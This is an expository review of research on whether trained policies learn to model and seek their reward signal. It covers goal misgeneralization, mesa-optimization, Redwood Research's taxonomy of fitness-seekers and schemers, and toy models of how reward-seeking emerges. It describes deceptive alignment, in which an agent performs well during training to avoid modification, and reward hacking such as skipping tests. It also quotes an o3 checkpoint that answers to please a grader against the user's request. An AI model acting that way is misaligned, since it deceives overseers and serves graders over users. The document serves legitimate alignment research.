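# When trained agents begin to model the objective behind their reward: the effects of model capacity and selection pressure

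## What it means for a policy to model its objective

Reinforcement learning trains software by trial and error. A program acts, a scoring process gives each attempt a number called the reward, and an algorithm adjusts the program to make high-scoring behaviour more likely. Game-playing agents learn this way, and so do large language models in the later stages of their training. The scoring determines which behaviour the algorithm strengthens, but not what the program learns in order to produce it. One program may score highly through habits that contain no information about the scoring, while another may score just as highly because it has an internal representation of what the scoring process rewards and acts on it.

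A program that has learned habits and one that models its scorer behave differently when circumstances change. The first keeps its habits, while the second adapts to whatever the scorer now seems to reward, including behavior its designers never intended. Which kind of program training produces may depend on the program's size and on how strongly and broadly training selects for high scores. Experiments have only recently been able to address this question for language models, as developers have begun to examine checkpoints, which are copies of a model saved at successive points in its training.

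The running example is CoinRun, a video game in which a character starts at the left of a level, dodges enemies and obstacles, and earns a reward of 10 for reaching a coin and nothing for anything else. Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2022), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained agents on levels where the coin was always at the far right, next to a wall. The policy is the trained network that chooses the moves. The grader is whatever process scores the policy's output, which in CoinRun is a rule in the game's code. For a language model, it might be a suite of software tests, a human rater, or a reward model (a second network that has learned to predict human ratings). The designers' intended objective is for the agent to collect coins. Running right is a proxy, a quantity that tracks the intended objective in training but may not track it in other situations.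 When the coin was somewhere else at test time, the agents generally ran past it to the end of the level. Langosco and colleagues call this goal misgeneralization, meaning that an agent trained on a correct reward competently pursues the wrong goal in a new situation.

Capacity means the range of computations a network can learn. Researchers usually measure it by counting the network's parameters, the adjustable numbers inside it. Selection pressure means how strongly training favours higher-scoring behaviour. Researchers can measure it by the number of update steps, the computing power used or the distance from the starting policy. Environment diversity means the number and variety of tasks that one policy trains on.

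### Four claims of increasing strength

The statement that a policy "models its objective" can mean at least four different things, and evidence for a weak claim can easily be mistaken for evidence for a strong one.

| Claim | What it means for the coin agent | Evidence it needs |
|---|---|---|
| The policy scores well | It reaches the coin in most training levels | Average reward on those levels |
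| The policy encodes features that predict reward | Its internal activity differs between "near the right-hand wall" and "far from it" | A probe, meaning a small classifier that reads the feature off the network's activity in fresh levels |
| The policy represents the objective or the grader | Some internal variable follows the coin, or the payout rule, even when the coin is nowhere near the wall | Probes in situations that separate what earns reward from whatever usually accompanies it |
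| Behaviour changes when that representation changes | Altering the variable sends the agent somewhere else | An intervention on the network's activity or on the model's beliefs, with a comparison of behaviour before and after |

A policy can score well while running any of many different algorithms. *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger et al., 2019) illustrates this with a bottle cap, which keeps water in the bottle but does not search for ways to do so. Its human designer did the searching. The paper defines an optimiser by the algorithm it runs, not by the results it produces.

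Encoding features that predict reward requires only a little more. Many training set-ups include a critic, a component that estimates future reward, so the design almost guarantees that such features exist somewhere in the system. The coin agent could detect the right-hand wall very precisely, and a probe for "reward is near" would succeed, even if the network represented nothing about coins. Researchers therefore need to separate the coin from the wall before concluding that the policy represents the objective.

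A model can also represent its objective without acting on it. For example, a language model may work out what its grader checks and still do what the user asked. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues at OpenAI and Apollo Research, 2026) therefore defines reward-seeking as requiring both that the model represents its grader and that its behaviour depends on what it believes the grader rewards. The paper treats reward-seeking as a matter of degree, and as a property of a model on a given kind of input. The same model might rely on habits of pleasing users in ordinary chat but reason about graders in a coding task that resembles its training.

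Metagaming is a related term for reasoning about feedback or oversight that lies outside the scenario the task presents. A model can metagame and still ignore the grader, or even act against it. It can also seek reward without metagaming if the task's text describes the grader and the model reasons only from that text.

### Modelling an objective and internalising it

Hubinger and colleagues distinguish two roles that a network's representation of what earns reward could play, a distinction they credit to the alignment researcher Paul Christiano. They call the criterion by which training selects among networks the base objective. Some networks may themselves search over possible actions for ones that do well by an internal criterion, which they call the mesa-objective. Internalising the base objective means that training has reshaped the mesa-objective until it agrees with the base objective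 reliably, in new situations as well as old ones. Modelling it means that the network represents the base objective as a fact about its surroundings, while its mesa-objective may be something else.

Goals tend to come from the parameter updates made during training, while facts can also come from the input. The coin agent can learn almost nothing about its objective from its input, because it sees only the pixels of the screen, and nothing on the screen describes the payout rule. A language model can read its instructions, the test files in its working directory and, in some settings, a description of how its answers will be scored. The distinction is imperfect, as Hubinger and colleagues note, because parameter updates can also add background knowledge about the base objective that never becomes a goal. Much of what a language model knows about graders presumably came this way, from the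 text it learned from before any reinforcement learning began.

Hubinger and colleagues use a small grid to illustrate how an agent can model an objective without internalising it. Training favours reaching corner A, while the agent's internal criterion favours reaching corner B in as many episodes as possible. There are five episodes, and the agent knows that training can modify it only after each of the first two. Heading for B at once gets it there only once, because training then rewrites its criterion, whereas heading for A twice and then switching gets it there three times. So an agent that models the base objective well enough, and cares about what happens after the next update, behaves perfectly for as long as training lasts. Hubinger and colleagues call this deceptive alignment. It requires a goal that extends across parameter updates, some model of the base objective, and an expectation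 that the threat of modification will end. The example assumes all three, so it shows that the strategy can serve the agent's goal, but not that training tends to produce it.

A policy can seek a grader's approval as an end in itself (terminal reward-seeking) or as a means to something else, such as avoiding modification or gaining later influence (instrumental reward-seeking). Højmark and colleagues include both in their definition because, while a grader is present, both lead the model to do what it believes earns approval. The two behave differently once the grader can no longer affect anything the model cares about, because the instrumental reward-seeker then has no reason to please the grader.

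Terminal reward-seeking is easy to confuse with internalising the objective. Suppose three agents all reach the coin in every training level. The first has learned to run right. The second pursues coins, so it has internalised the objective its designers intended. The third, a terminal reward-seeker, pursues whatever the scoring rule rewards and has learned that the rule rewards coins. Moving the coin distinguishes the first agent from the other two. To distinguish the second from the third, the experimenter has to change the rule, for example to reward gems instead, and let the agents learn of the change. The second agent will then keep collecting coins, while the third will switch to gems.

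### Reward-seeking without reward hacking, and the reverse

Reward hacking means scoring well in a way the designers did not intend. The term describes what a policy does, not what it represents. The companion post *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (Højmark et al., 2026) gives the example of a coding model that adds an instruction to skip any test it finds difficult. Skipped tests do not fail, so the score goes up. A model could do this every time out of a narrow learned habit, without representing scoring at all. In the best-known older case, an agent trained on the boat-racing game CoastRunners learned to circle endlessly, crashing into targets that gave points, and never finished the race.

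In the reverse case, a model must choose between keeping a promise to a supervisor and breaking it to finish a task. It infers that the grader is checking for honesty, so it keeps the promise. The model has exploited nothing and has behaved exactly as its designers hoped, but it would have broken the promise if it had believed that the grader rewarded finished tasks.

The two categories are hard to separate in practice because awareness of graders comes in degrees. Højmark and colleagues expect that models with sophisticated, general hacks are more likely than others to be broad reward-seekers. This is a reason to look for reward-seeking among reward hackers, but counting hacks does not measure it.

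### Why behaviour alone cannot settle the matter

Many reward functions fit an agent's behaviour in one environment, even when that behaviour is completely known. This is the basic negative result of inverse reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning that tries to infer the reward function an agent maximises from its behaviour. Working out a policy's objective by observing it is almost exactly the same problem, so even extensive observation may not reveal the objective.

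Amin and Singh (2016), in *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, give three reasons why an agent's behaviour may not determine its reward function. First, a reward function that is the same everywhere makes every behaviour optimal, so it fits whatever the agent does. Second, multiplying all rewards by a positive number, or adding a constant to each, doesn't change the agent's choices. Third, the agent may never face a choice in its environment that would distinguish two candidate rewards. This happens in CoinRun, where the same moves are optimal in every training level whether the agent gets 10 for reaching the coin or 10 for reaching the right-hand wall.

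Some of the ambiguity has a precise form, known as potential shaping, which Andrew Ng and colleagues described in 1999. Take any function Φ that assigns a number to each state of the game, with zero for states that end the episode. Let R be the original reward, s the state before a move, s′ the state after it, and γ a discount between 0 and 1 that shrinks later rewards. Then define a new reward:

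R′ = R + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

Over a full episode, the added terms cancel except for −Φ of the starting state, which no action can affect. R and R′ therefore have the same optimal policies. If Φ is the agent's horizontal position and γ is close to 1, R′ adds a small reward for each step to the right and subtracts the total when the episode ends. It looks like a reward for going right, but it ranks policies exactly as the coin reward does.

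Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, count how much freedom remains. They study agents that receive a bonus for randomness, so that the probabilities of different actions reveal how much better one is than another, which is more than an ordinary optimal agent gives away. Even so, for any function v that assigns a value to each state, there is exactly one reward function that yields both those values and the observed policy π:

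f(s, a) = λ log π(a|s) + v(s) − γ Σ T(s′|s, a) v(s′)

Here a is the action, λ is the weight on the randomness bonus, and T(s′|s, a) is the probability that the action leads to s′. The sum runs over all possible next states. In a game with 100 states and 4 actions, the reward function contains 400 numbers and the policy supplies 300 independent constraints, so 100 of the numbers can take any values.

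None of this does harm while the environment stays fixed, because the policy is optimal there under every reward function that fits it. Problems can arise when the environment changes. Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022), in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, prove that an optimal agent's recorded behaviour leaves the reward effectively unconstrained in states it never visits, except that rewards there must not make it better for the agent to go to those states. *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives a similar result for continuous settings, where the reward is identifiable up to potential shaping and changes on events that never occur under the optimal policy. A level with its coin in the middle is an unvisited state of this sort for an agent trained only on levels with the coin at the end. Skalse and colleagues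 also consider a deployment environment whose dynamics differ from those of training. They show that, for any pattern of rewards where the dynamics differ, some reward function both fits the training behaviour perfectly and assigns that pattern. This stronger result requires the reward to be able to vary with the state an action leads to.

These theorems concern an outside observer, but the training algorithm is limited in much the same way. It strengthens behaviour according to the reward that behaviour earned, so it does not favour an agent that pursues coins over one that runs right when both earn a reward of 10. The theorems also assume that the agent maximises some reward function. A trained network may contain no such function, so its behaviour is even weaker evidence of what it contains.

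Varying the environment makes it much easier to infer a reward function from behaviour. Amin and Singh show that an experimenter who can choose the dynamics freely needs only a few experiments to recover a non-constant reward function, up to scale and an added constant. Cao and colleagues show that similar recovery is possible from behaviour under two different discount rates or in sufficiently different environments. Moving the coin is an experiment of this type. But these results assume that the agent acts optimally or departs from optimality in a known way. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, drop that assumption and prove that no amount of observed behaviour, in any number of environments, uniquely divides a policy into a goal and a method of planning for it. Preferring simpler explanations does not solve this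 problem. An agent that runs past a relocated coin might be heading for the wall, or it might pursue coins but fail to recognise one without a wall beside it. Distinguishing these explanations requires something beyond behaviour, either an assumption about the agent's competence or an examination of the network's internals.

Reward-seeking in language models is a harder version of the problem. A model that does what its designers intend and one that does what its grader rewards give the same answers whenever the grader and the designers agree. Designers usually correct an agent that follows a proxy by adding training situations where the proxy and the intended objective differ, as with coins in random places. This works because the grader penalises the agent for following the proxy. But when the proxy is the grader's own judgement, following it earns full reward in every new situation.

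A model's written reasoning occasionally shows that it is acting on a belief about its grader. In one transcript that Højmark and colleagues reproduce, a user asks a late checkpoint of OpenAI's o3 model for a random odd number, but a stray block of metadata describes a grader that rewards even numbers. The model reasons that it should output an even number and answers 4. Højmark and colleagues describe their published transcripts as cherry-picked, and written reasoning is not a reliable guide because a model can act on a belief about its grader without writing it down. Their systematic test instead gives two copies of one model opposite beliefs about the grader and compares what the copies do.

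### What exactly the policy might be tracking

"The grader" and "the reward" refer loosely to several steps in a causal chain. A language model's answer passes or fails some tests, and the grader issues a score. The training code turns the score into an update, which strengthens some tendencies. The tendencies that survive shape the model that the developer deploys. A policy might represent and pursue the outcome of any of these steps, and in ordinary training these outcomes are correlated.

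Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers*, a January 2026 essay from an AI safety research group, sorts out the possibilities. It uses "fitness" in the evolutionary sense, for whatever leads training and the developer to keep a pattern of behaviour. A fitness-seeker pursues influence on the deployed model's behaviour, or something that lies just before that influence in the causal chain. The essay describes three idealised kinds:

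- A reward-on-the-episode seeker pursues a high score on the current episode, meaning the set of actions that share one reward. This is the classic reward-seeker.
- A return-on-the-action seeker pursues whatever reinforces the single action it is taking. In basic reinforcement learning that quantity is the return, the sum of rewards from that moment on with later ones discounted: G = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …
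- A deployment influence seeker pursues being the system that does the work after training, and would give up reward to secure it.

Language models commonly receive one reward at the end of an episode. Every action in the episode then has the same return, equal to that reward, so a policy that seeks return behaves exactly like one that seeks reward. Details of the training algorithm can make the two behave differently, such as a cap on how far one update may shift the probability of any single action.

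"Reward" could mean the literal number that the training code uses, the score a reward model would assign, or good performance by the training criteria. Redwood Research counts seeking any of these as reward-seeking, but the differences can affect what training reinforces. An earlier Redwood Research essay describes a hypothetical AI that seeks a high reward number in the log files. If it edits the logs but not the number used for training, training won't reinforce the edit.

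Two other kinds of motive fall outside the family, although they can produce the same behaviour in training. A schemer wants influence for the sake of some further consequence, as the agent in the grid did. A kludge is a collection of narrower drives that happen to produce high-scoring behaviour together. Redwood Research also excludes rote tricks, such as hardcoding the answer to a faulty test, and classes them as reward hacking.

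One proposed way to tell some of these apart is an "honest test". Developers truthfully offer a model full control of its own weights and training process inside an isolated container, and watch whether it sets its reward to the maximum. A model that seeks reward on the episode should accept, since nothing after the episode matters to it. A model that seeks influence in deployment should decline, because accepting would give the developers a reason to replace it. The test works only if the model believes the offer, and a model that has encountered many staged scenarios has reason to doubt it.

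The contrastive test of Højmark and colleagues is not designed to distinguish a model that seeks a high score from one that seeks to survive in its present form. Their definition deliberately covers training rewards, evaluation graders and deployment monitors, so a model whose behaviour follows its beliefs about the grader might have either motive. The finer categories remain theoretical. Redwood Research expects real motives to be mixed and the boundaries blurry, and its later essay, *Risk from fitness-seeking AIs* (2026), describes its analysis as speculation about the future.

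## Why training can favour a policy that models its reward, and why it need not

A training algorithm strengthens the behaviour that earned reward, however the network produced it. It therefore favours policies that model their reward only if such policies score higher than ones built from habits, or are easier for the algorithm to find. The most detailed early argument for such an advantage concerns a related but broader class of networks, learned optimisers, which search over possible actions for ones that do well by an internal criterion. In 2019 Hubinger and colleagues argued that varied tasks, large networks and a preference for compact solutions all make learned optimisers more likely.

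### Why varied tasks and large networks might favour search

The argument assumes that good performance requires a minimum amount of selection. Hubinger and colleagues measure selection in bits, where each bit halves the set of remaining policies, so picking one policy out of 1,024 takes ten bits. The training algorithm can do this selection in advance by tuning the network's heuristics, or the network can do some of it while acting by comparing possible moves. In tic-tac-toe, a few simple rules give perfect play, so search adds nothing. In chess and Go, the best programs of the time combined what they had learned with search during the game.

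The next premise is that training has to spread its effort over every situation the network might meet, while a network that searches can concentrate on the situation in front of it. Suppose there are N kinds of situation, each needing a completely different policy, and training supplies P bits of selection in total. Building a network that can do x bits of search costs f(x) of those bits. The rest goes into habits, divided among the N situations. The selection that reaches each situation is then:

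(P − f(x))/N + x

The model assumes that training settles on the x that maximises this total. Setting the derivative to zero gives f′(x) = N, so improving the search raises the total until one more bit of search requires N bits of training. For illustration, if P = 1,000 and f(x) = x², then with 10 kinds of situation the best x is 5 and search supplies about 5% of the total. With 40 kinds, the best x rises to 20 and search supplies 57%.

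Hubinger and colleagues call this a toy model with questionable assumptions. One is that the difficulty of building a searching network barely depends on how varied the environment is, which they defend by arguing that search is a general procedure that looks much the same everywhere. But a network must predict the results of its actions to search usefully, and learning to predict a more varied world may be harder. If f grows with N, the advantage of search shrinks and could disappear.

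The argument that training favours compact solutions doesn't depend on having many environments. Training methods tend to favour simple functions, sometimes because the designers penalise complexity and sometimes because of the network's structure. For example, a network might have to output a path through one long, complicated maze. Storing every turn takes a lot of information, while storing a procedure for solving mazes takes little. A training method with a strong enough bias towards short descriptions might therefore find a general maze-solver even if the network was trained on only one maze. Compression helps when the details vary but the structure stays the same, as in chess positions, but not when a network has to memorise random labels.

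Greater model capacity can make learned search either more or less likely. A network with more capacity can implement more kinds of algorithm, so training is more likely to be able to reach one that searches. But a small network must compress its policy to perform well, while a very large one has room to store the list of turns. So the argument doesn't imply that the chance of learned search rises steadily with parameter count. It also matters what the parameters can do. A lookup table that stores the right output for every input separately can have billions of entries, but Hubinger and colleagues note that it will never be an optimiser.

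Gradient descent may have difficulty reaching a network even if that network would score highly. It changes the parameters a little at a time in whatever direction improves the score, so it needs a path along which nearly every step helps. There may be no such path to a planning algorithm if a half-built one scores no better than none at all. Hubinger and colleagues also expect that penalising long computations favours ready-made heuristics, while letting a network store and reuse intermediate results favours search.

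Even if training does produce a network that searches, its search criterion could easily be a proxy for the reward. Hubinger and colleagues describe proxies as a form of pre-computation, in which training finds what usually leads to reward and builds that into the network's goals. In their example, a child who cared only about spreading its genes would have to work out that stubbing its toe slightly lowers its chance of reproducing twenty years later. A child who dislikes pain can learn to avoid the injury without that calculation. Complex environments make such shortcuts more valuable and offer more of them, so the variety that favours search may also favour searching for a proxy.

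A larger network helps with one part of this problem because it can represent a complicated objective more accurately, but it also makes a learned optimiser more likely. Hubinger and colleagues therefore call capacity both a blessing and a curse. They leave open how it affects deceptive alignment, where an agent performs well in training to protect a different goal.

### How information about the objective gets in

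A policy can model its objective only if information about the objective reaches it, and training updates are one way this can happen. Hubinger and colleagues point out that small pieces of information about what earns reward can each raise the score a little, for example by improving the network's predictions of which tasks it will receive. This gives gradient descent the incremental improvements it needs, and the network can learn these facts as it would learn anything else about its environment. It doesn't need a concept of training or of itself, so even a fairly limited network could learn this way.

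A more capable network can also work out its situation from its inputs. For example, developers might train an agent to forecast technology stocks and give it data on current AI research to improve its forecasts. The agent could learn from this data what kind of system it is and how such systems are trained. Even without the data, a sufficiently advanced agent might reason about why it keeps receiving these particular tasks, or notice that it is well designed for some purpose.

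A preference for compact networks gives an advantage to agents that get information about the objective from their inputs. An agent that has internalised its objective stores all of it in its parameters, while an agent that models the objective can look up part of it each time, as a coding model can read a test file instead of remembering what every test checks. The lookup takes computation, so a penalty on time would favour the agent that has internalised the objective.

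Speed may also favour modelling. Each gradient update makes only a small correction, while an agent that can reason about its situation may improve its model of the objective much faster, especially if it keeps memories between episodes. Hubinger and colleagues conclude that modelling could outpace internalisation, and that with enough training on sufficiently diverse tasks the network will plausibly have to represent the objective fully. They report no experiment on either point and describe their conclusions as speculative.

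### Reward strengthens what is already there

In *Reward is not the optimization target* (2022), the alignment researcher Alex Turner argues that the fact that training selects for reward does not mean the trained agent wants reward. A reward triggers an update to the network that makes certain actions more likely in certain kinds of situation. If a robot receives a reward for putting rubbish in a bin, the update strengthens the computations that led it to do so, such as those for detecting rubbish and moving its arm. The update cannot strengthen thoughts about reward unless the robot was already computing something about reward.

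An explanation of reward-focused thought has to cover why the thought occurs in the first place. Someone might object that the robot could stumble on the thought "putting rubbish away leads to reward" early in training, and that the update would then strengthen it. Turner replies that a robot working in a blue room could equally stumble on "putting rubbish away leads to the wall being blue", yet nobody expects it to become obsessed with blue walls.

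He also responds to the selection argument by pointing out that evolution selected organisms for genetic fitness, yet humans mostly don't pursue it as a goal. Selecting for something therefore doesn't guarantee an agent that wants it. Training that selects for reward also selects for everything that reliably accompanies reward. If an agent earns reward exactly when it reaches a goal, and the goal is the only red object, then training selects as strongly for reaching red things as for reaching the goal. The CoinRun agent, for example, learned to run right because the coin was always at the right end of the level.

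Some theorems guarantee that reinforcement learning finds the policy with the highest reward. Turner argues that they don't apply to realistic agents, because they assume the algorithm takes account of every state and action. Under those conditions, an agent would eventually seek out a very rewarding drug on the far side of the world. A real agent never tries most of what it could do, and it may have reasons to avoid some actions. An agent that already cares about tidying rooms, and understands that pressing its own reward button would change what it cares about, would decline to press it.

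Turner's claim is narrower than his title suggests. He defines a reward optimiser as an agent that, given the choice, reliably takes reward without completing the task instead of completing the task without reward. This is close to terminal reward-seeking, so a policy that tries to avoid modification by working out what its grader checks could fall outside the definition. In a note added in 2023, he also limits the essay to model-free policy gradient methods, which adjust a policy based on its rewards without building a separate model of the environment.

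Two passages in the essay matter more now than they did in 2022. In one, Turner concedes that a broad curriculum might strengthen reward-based thinking, because tasks as different as solving mazes and writing sonnets would all reinforce it, while each task would reinforce its specialised skills only in its own context. In the other, he says that he has not analysed reinforcement learning on a language model already trained on text. Such a model has been trained on text about reward before reinforcement learning begins, so the thought that the robot lacked may already be there to strengthen. For language models, Turner has since dropped the argument that early agents have no concept of reward, but he still doubts that ordinary training will produce policies whose main goal is the reward signal.

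### Why a policy might never learn the concept

A policy can sometimes earn full reward without any concept of reward. An extreme example is a lookup table that lists a good action for every situation in training. It scores perfectly on those situations, so further training on them creates no pressure to change it. Longer training therefore doesn't force a policy to represent what is rewarded. The table fails only in situations it doesn't list, so the number of different environments may matter more than the number of updates.

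Richard Ngo, another AI researcher, argues that reward is an unnatural concept for a policy to adopt as a goal. A policy receives text, images or video during an episode, but it usually doesn't receive its reward as an input. Ngo compares this with evolution, where caring about children was easier to learn than caring about genes because people can see their children. The concept of reward also depends on details of the training algorithm and has no obvious meaning once training stops. Ngo accepts that a policy might eventually adopt reward as a goal, but he questions whether it would do so before acquiring other goals. A policy that already has lasting goals would have a reason to pursue reward as a means and no need to adopt it as an end.

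There are two reasonable replies to this argument. Where training uses a critic, part of the system already predicts reward, so the concept may be readily available to the policy. Human graders also make mistakes, and whenever a flawed answer looks good to the grader, a policy that tracks the grader's judgement scores higher than one that tracks whether the task was done. Ngo's argument is therefore strongest where the grader is accurate and hidden from the policy, as in CoinRun. It is weaker for a language model that has learned a good deal about how graders work and whose grader has exploitable faults.

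None of this shows how often training should favour reward-focused thinking. If habits can score almost as well, the outcome depends on the difference in score and how quickly each alternative improves, and a mathematical model can at least represent both.

### A toy model of the competition

*Physics of RL* (2026), an essay on the emergence of reward-seeking, models training as a competition between attempts in which the policy reasons about what the grader rewards and attempts in which it doesn't. The essay calls a model a reward-seeker, terminal or instrumental, if it habitually reasons this way across a set of environments and acts on the reasoning.

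Let p be the probability that the policy reasons about reward in a given attempt. Let r₁ be its average score when it does and r₀ its average score when it doesn't. Its overall expected reward is:

J = p·r₁ + (1 − p)·r₀

The essay calls r₁ the reward-seeking skill and r₀ the local skill, because it imagines that r₀ comes from habits that work in one environment and may not carry over to others. It calls r₁ − r₀ the skill gap. Both skills can eventually reach the same maximum, and each improves in proportion to how often the policy uses it.

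The equations that follow are a reconstruction from these verbal assumptions, and the worked numbers are illustrative arithmetic, not results from the essay. The essay describes each probability and skill through a quantity that can take any value and that an S-shaped function converts into a number between 0 and 1. For p, that quantity is the log-odds, z = ln(p/(1 − p)). If training moves z in the direction that raises J, then:

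dz/dt = p(1 − p)(r₁ − r₀)

The last factor is what the policy gains by reasoning about reward. The factor p(1 − p) makes the change slow when the policy almost never reasons this way, because training then has few examples to learn from. Writing u and v for the log-odds of r₁ and r₀, and a and b for their learning rates, the skills follow the same pattern:

du/dt = a·p·r₁(1 − r₁)

dv/dt = b·(1 − p)·r₀(1 − r₀)

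The essay calls a and b learnabilities. Time is in arbitrary units, fixed by setting the learning rate of z to 1.

Now take a policy that reasons about reward in 1% of attempts, and suppose the reasoning doubles its score, so that p = 0.01, r₁ = 0.6 and r₀ = 0.3. While p is small, the equation for z implies that p grows at a rate of about (r₁ − r₀)p². If the gap stays at 0.3, this has a simple solution:

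1/p(t) = 1/p(0) − 0.3t

The right-hand side starts at 100 and reaches zero after 100/0.3, or about 333, time units, which is the approximate moment of take-off. The approximation fails once p is no longer small, and solving the full equation gives 361 units for p to reach 50%. The increase from 1% to 2% takes almost half of that time. Someone watching this policy would see very little change for most of training and then a rapid rise, although the equations stay the same throughout.

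Meanwhile, the local skill also improves. Since the policy uses it in 99% of attempts, r₀ grows at a rate of about b[r₀(1 − r₀)]². It therefore takes about 5.2/b units of time to rise from 0.3 to 0.6, which is the integral of 1/[r₀(1 − r₀)]² between those values, divided by b. If b = 1, the gap closes after 5.2 units, long before take-off, while p rises from 1% to less than 1.02%. After that, reasoning about reward gives the policy no advantage, so p stops growing.

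So a doubled score isn't enough here. In a single environment, this policy becomes a reward-seeker only if its local skill improves very slowly, with b below roughly 5.2/333, or 0.016, or if its reward-seeking skill improves very fast. *Physics of RL* calls this difference a learnability gap, and it can make up for having no skill gap at the start, but it has to be large. At p = 0.01 the policy practises its local skill 99 times as often as its reward-seeking skill, so two equally good skills improve at the same pace only if a is 99 times b.

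It isn't obvious which skill should be easier to learn. A policy that thinks about its grader may try strategies it would otherwise never have tried, and may apply what it learns about one grader to others. But one commenter on the essay points out that a task-specific drive may make the best strategies for that task easier to notice.

### Why the number of environments matters

The picture changes when one policy trains on many environments and lessons from one carry over to the others. *Physics of RL* allows for transfer of all three quantities, so practice in one environment can raise the tendency to reason about reward, the reward-seeking skill and the local skill elsewhere. The simplest case has N identical environments. If an update in one environment has c times its full effect in each of the others, then every environment receives M times the update it would have received alone:

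M = 1 + c(N − 1)

With full transfer (c = 1), M equals N. With no transfer (c = 0), M stays at 1 however many environments there are.

Suppose the tendency to reason about reward transfers between environments but local skills don't, which is close to the case the essay uses for its main result. In the running example, take-off now needs 333/M units, while the local skill still catches up after 5.2/b. Reward-seeking wins if take-off comes first, which for b = 1 requires M to exceed 333/5.2, or about 64. If transfer is complete, the policy becomes a reward-seeker when it trains on more than about 64 environments. If half of each lesson transfers, it needs about 127. The essay calls the smallest number of environments at which reward-seeking wins the critical diversity.

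This estimate is crude because it treats the skill gap as constant until it suddenly closes. If r₀ improves gradually while r₁ stays fixed, the required M roughly doubles, to 122. If r₁ improves as well, with the same transfer and with a = b = 1, solving the equations numerically gives a required M between 30 and 40. The figure depends heavily on the assumptions.

The way it varies with p is more robust. Define q = M·p. While p is small, q grows at a rate of (r₁ − r₀)q², and the reward-seeking skill improves in proportion to q, provided it transfers as well as the tendency does. The local skill improves at a rate that depends on neither M nor p, so M and p affect the outcome only through their product. Reward-seeking takes off if q starts above some critical value, and the M needed is that value divided by the starting p. A policy that starts out reasoning about reward a tenth as often therefore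 needs ten times as many environments, at least when N is large enough for M to be roughly c·N.

This agrees with the shape of the result in *Physics of RL*, where the boundary between the two outcomes is roughly a straight line on a log-log plot of the number of environments against the starting probability, as a relationship of the form 1/p would be.

The result depends on the update rule, however. The essay compares its equations to replicator dynamics, which biologists use to describe competition between types that reproduce at different rates. In pure replicator dynamics, the log-odds change at a rate equal to the difference in success:

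dz/dt = r₁ − r₀

The factor p(1 − p) is gone, so rarity no longer slows the change in z. For p to rise from 0.01 to 50%, z has to increase by 4.6. With a gap of 0.3, this takes 15 time units instead of 361. Each tenfold reduction in the starting p adds about 2.3 to the required increase in z, so the required number of environments grows with the logarithm of 1/p. The table compares the two rules, using the simple estimate with a constant gap of 0.3 and b = 1.

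| Starting probability of reasoning about reward | M needed if dz/dt = p(1 − p)(r₁ − r₀) | M needed if dz/dt = r₁ − r₀ |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 64 | 2.9 |
| 0.1% | 640 | 4.4 |
| 0.01% | 6,400 | 5.9 |

Under the first rule, a developer could hope to prevent reward-seeking by making its starting probability very small, but this would achieve little under the second. Ordinary policy gradient training implies the first rule for a choice between two options, and the straight line in the essay fits that rule better. But a training method that compensated for how rarely a pattern appears would behave more like the second, so the 1/p relationship isn't a general law of reinforcement learning.

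Real environments differ from one another, so *Physics of RL* also simulates environments with different starting skills and learning rates, where transfer weakens as environments become less alike. Reward-seeking again increases with the number of environments, and the scaling is similar whether the environments vary along 4 dimensions or 100. This holds if reasoning about reward helps on average and transfers at least as well as local skills do. The absolute numbers mean little, because the essay rescales each version so that its critical diversity falls in a convenient range. An AI coding model wrote the simulation code, and the essay doesn't compare the output with any real training run.

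### What would change the result

The toy model's result depends mainly on the assumption that reward-seeking transfers between environments better than its rivals. If local skills transferred equally well, extra environments would speed up everything by the same factor, and N would have no effect on which side won. Some useful skills do transfer. A commenter on *Physics of RL* gives the example of arithmetic, which helps in many environments and has nothing to do with reward. Reading instructions carefully and following them is another example, and it matters more because it could compete directly with thinking about the grader. A policy that learned this habit would also gain from every additional environment, but the toy model classes the habit as local, along with narrow tricks. The model therefore gives a reason to expect that varied training favours general strategies over narrow ones,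 but much less reason to expect that the general strategy will be reward-seeking.

A persistent skill gap could favour reward-seeking over honest instruction-following. The model contains no lasting gap because both skills can reach the same maximum, but real graders may create one. If some tests are faulty and accept wrong answers, a policy that thinks about the tests can pass when a policy that just does the task fails.

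The commenter who gave the arithmetic example also objects that the model includes no penalty for extra reasoning. Such a penalty could favour reward-seeking or count against it. If reward-seeking works everywhere while local skills have to be learned one by one, it is an easier way to reach the same performance, and training should favour it however rare it is at the start. But if reward-seeking only works by drawing on the local skill for each task, the policy has to learn that skill anyway, and thinking about the grader is extra work.

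A simple way to include the expense is to subtract a fixed cost k from the score whenever the policy reasons about reward:

dz/dt = p(1 − p)(r₁ − r₀ − k)

If reasoning about reward lowers the score by 0.1 in the running example, the effective gap is 0.2 and take-off takes 500 units instead of 333. The long-run effect is greater, because once both skills approach their common maximum, the bracket turns negative and training starts to remove the reasoning. This may take a long time if reward-seeking is already dominant, since a policy that reasons about reward in 99% of attempts hardly practises its local skill. But any real penalty, such as one on long answers, undermines the idea that reward-seeking persists simply because it never lowers the score. *Physics of RL* sets such penalties aside when it claims that reward-seeking is always fit under training.

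The model also treats the two skills as separate, so what a policy learns while not thinking about reward doesn't improve its performance when it does. The essay says this is probably unrealistic, since a coding model that learns to write better code will presumably write better code whether or not it is thinking about reward. If the local skill feeds into the reward-seeking skill but not the reverse, r₁ rises along with r₀, the gap closes more slowly or not at all, and reward-seeking wins more easily. The essay suggests this version as an improvement but leaves it out to study the harder case. If the two skills overlap completely, the gap is zero throughout and p doesn't move.

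Some simplifications are harder to fix. The model sorts every attempt into one of two types, but a policy might think briefly about its grader and then ignore the thought. The model also doesn't distinguish harmful reward-seeking from harmless reward-seeking. In a reply to a comment, the author says a reward-seeker could behave well in new situations, for instance by considering what a good grader would approve of.

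### When starting points decide the outcome

If reward-seeking and honest task completion earn the same reward, the skill gap is zero and the model above predicts no change in p. In 2026, Geodesic, a group that studies how a model's condition before reinforcement learning affects what it learns, published a toy model that shows why training can still favour one of the two. The toy model has at least three options, so that two can be equally good while another is worse.

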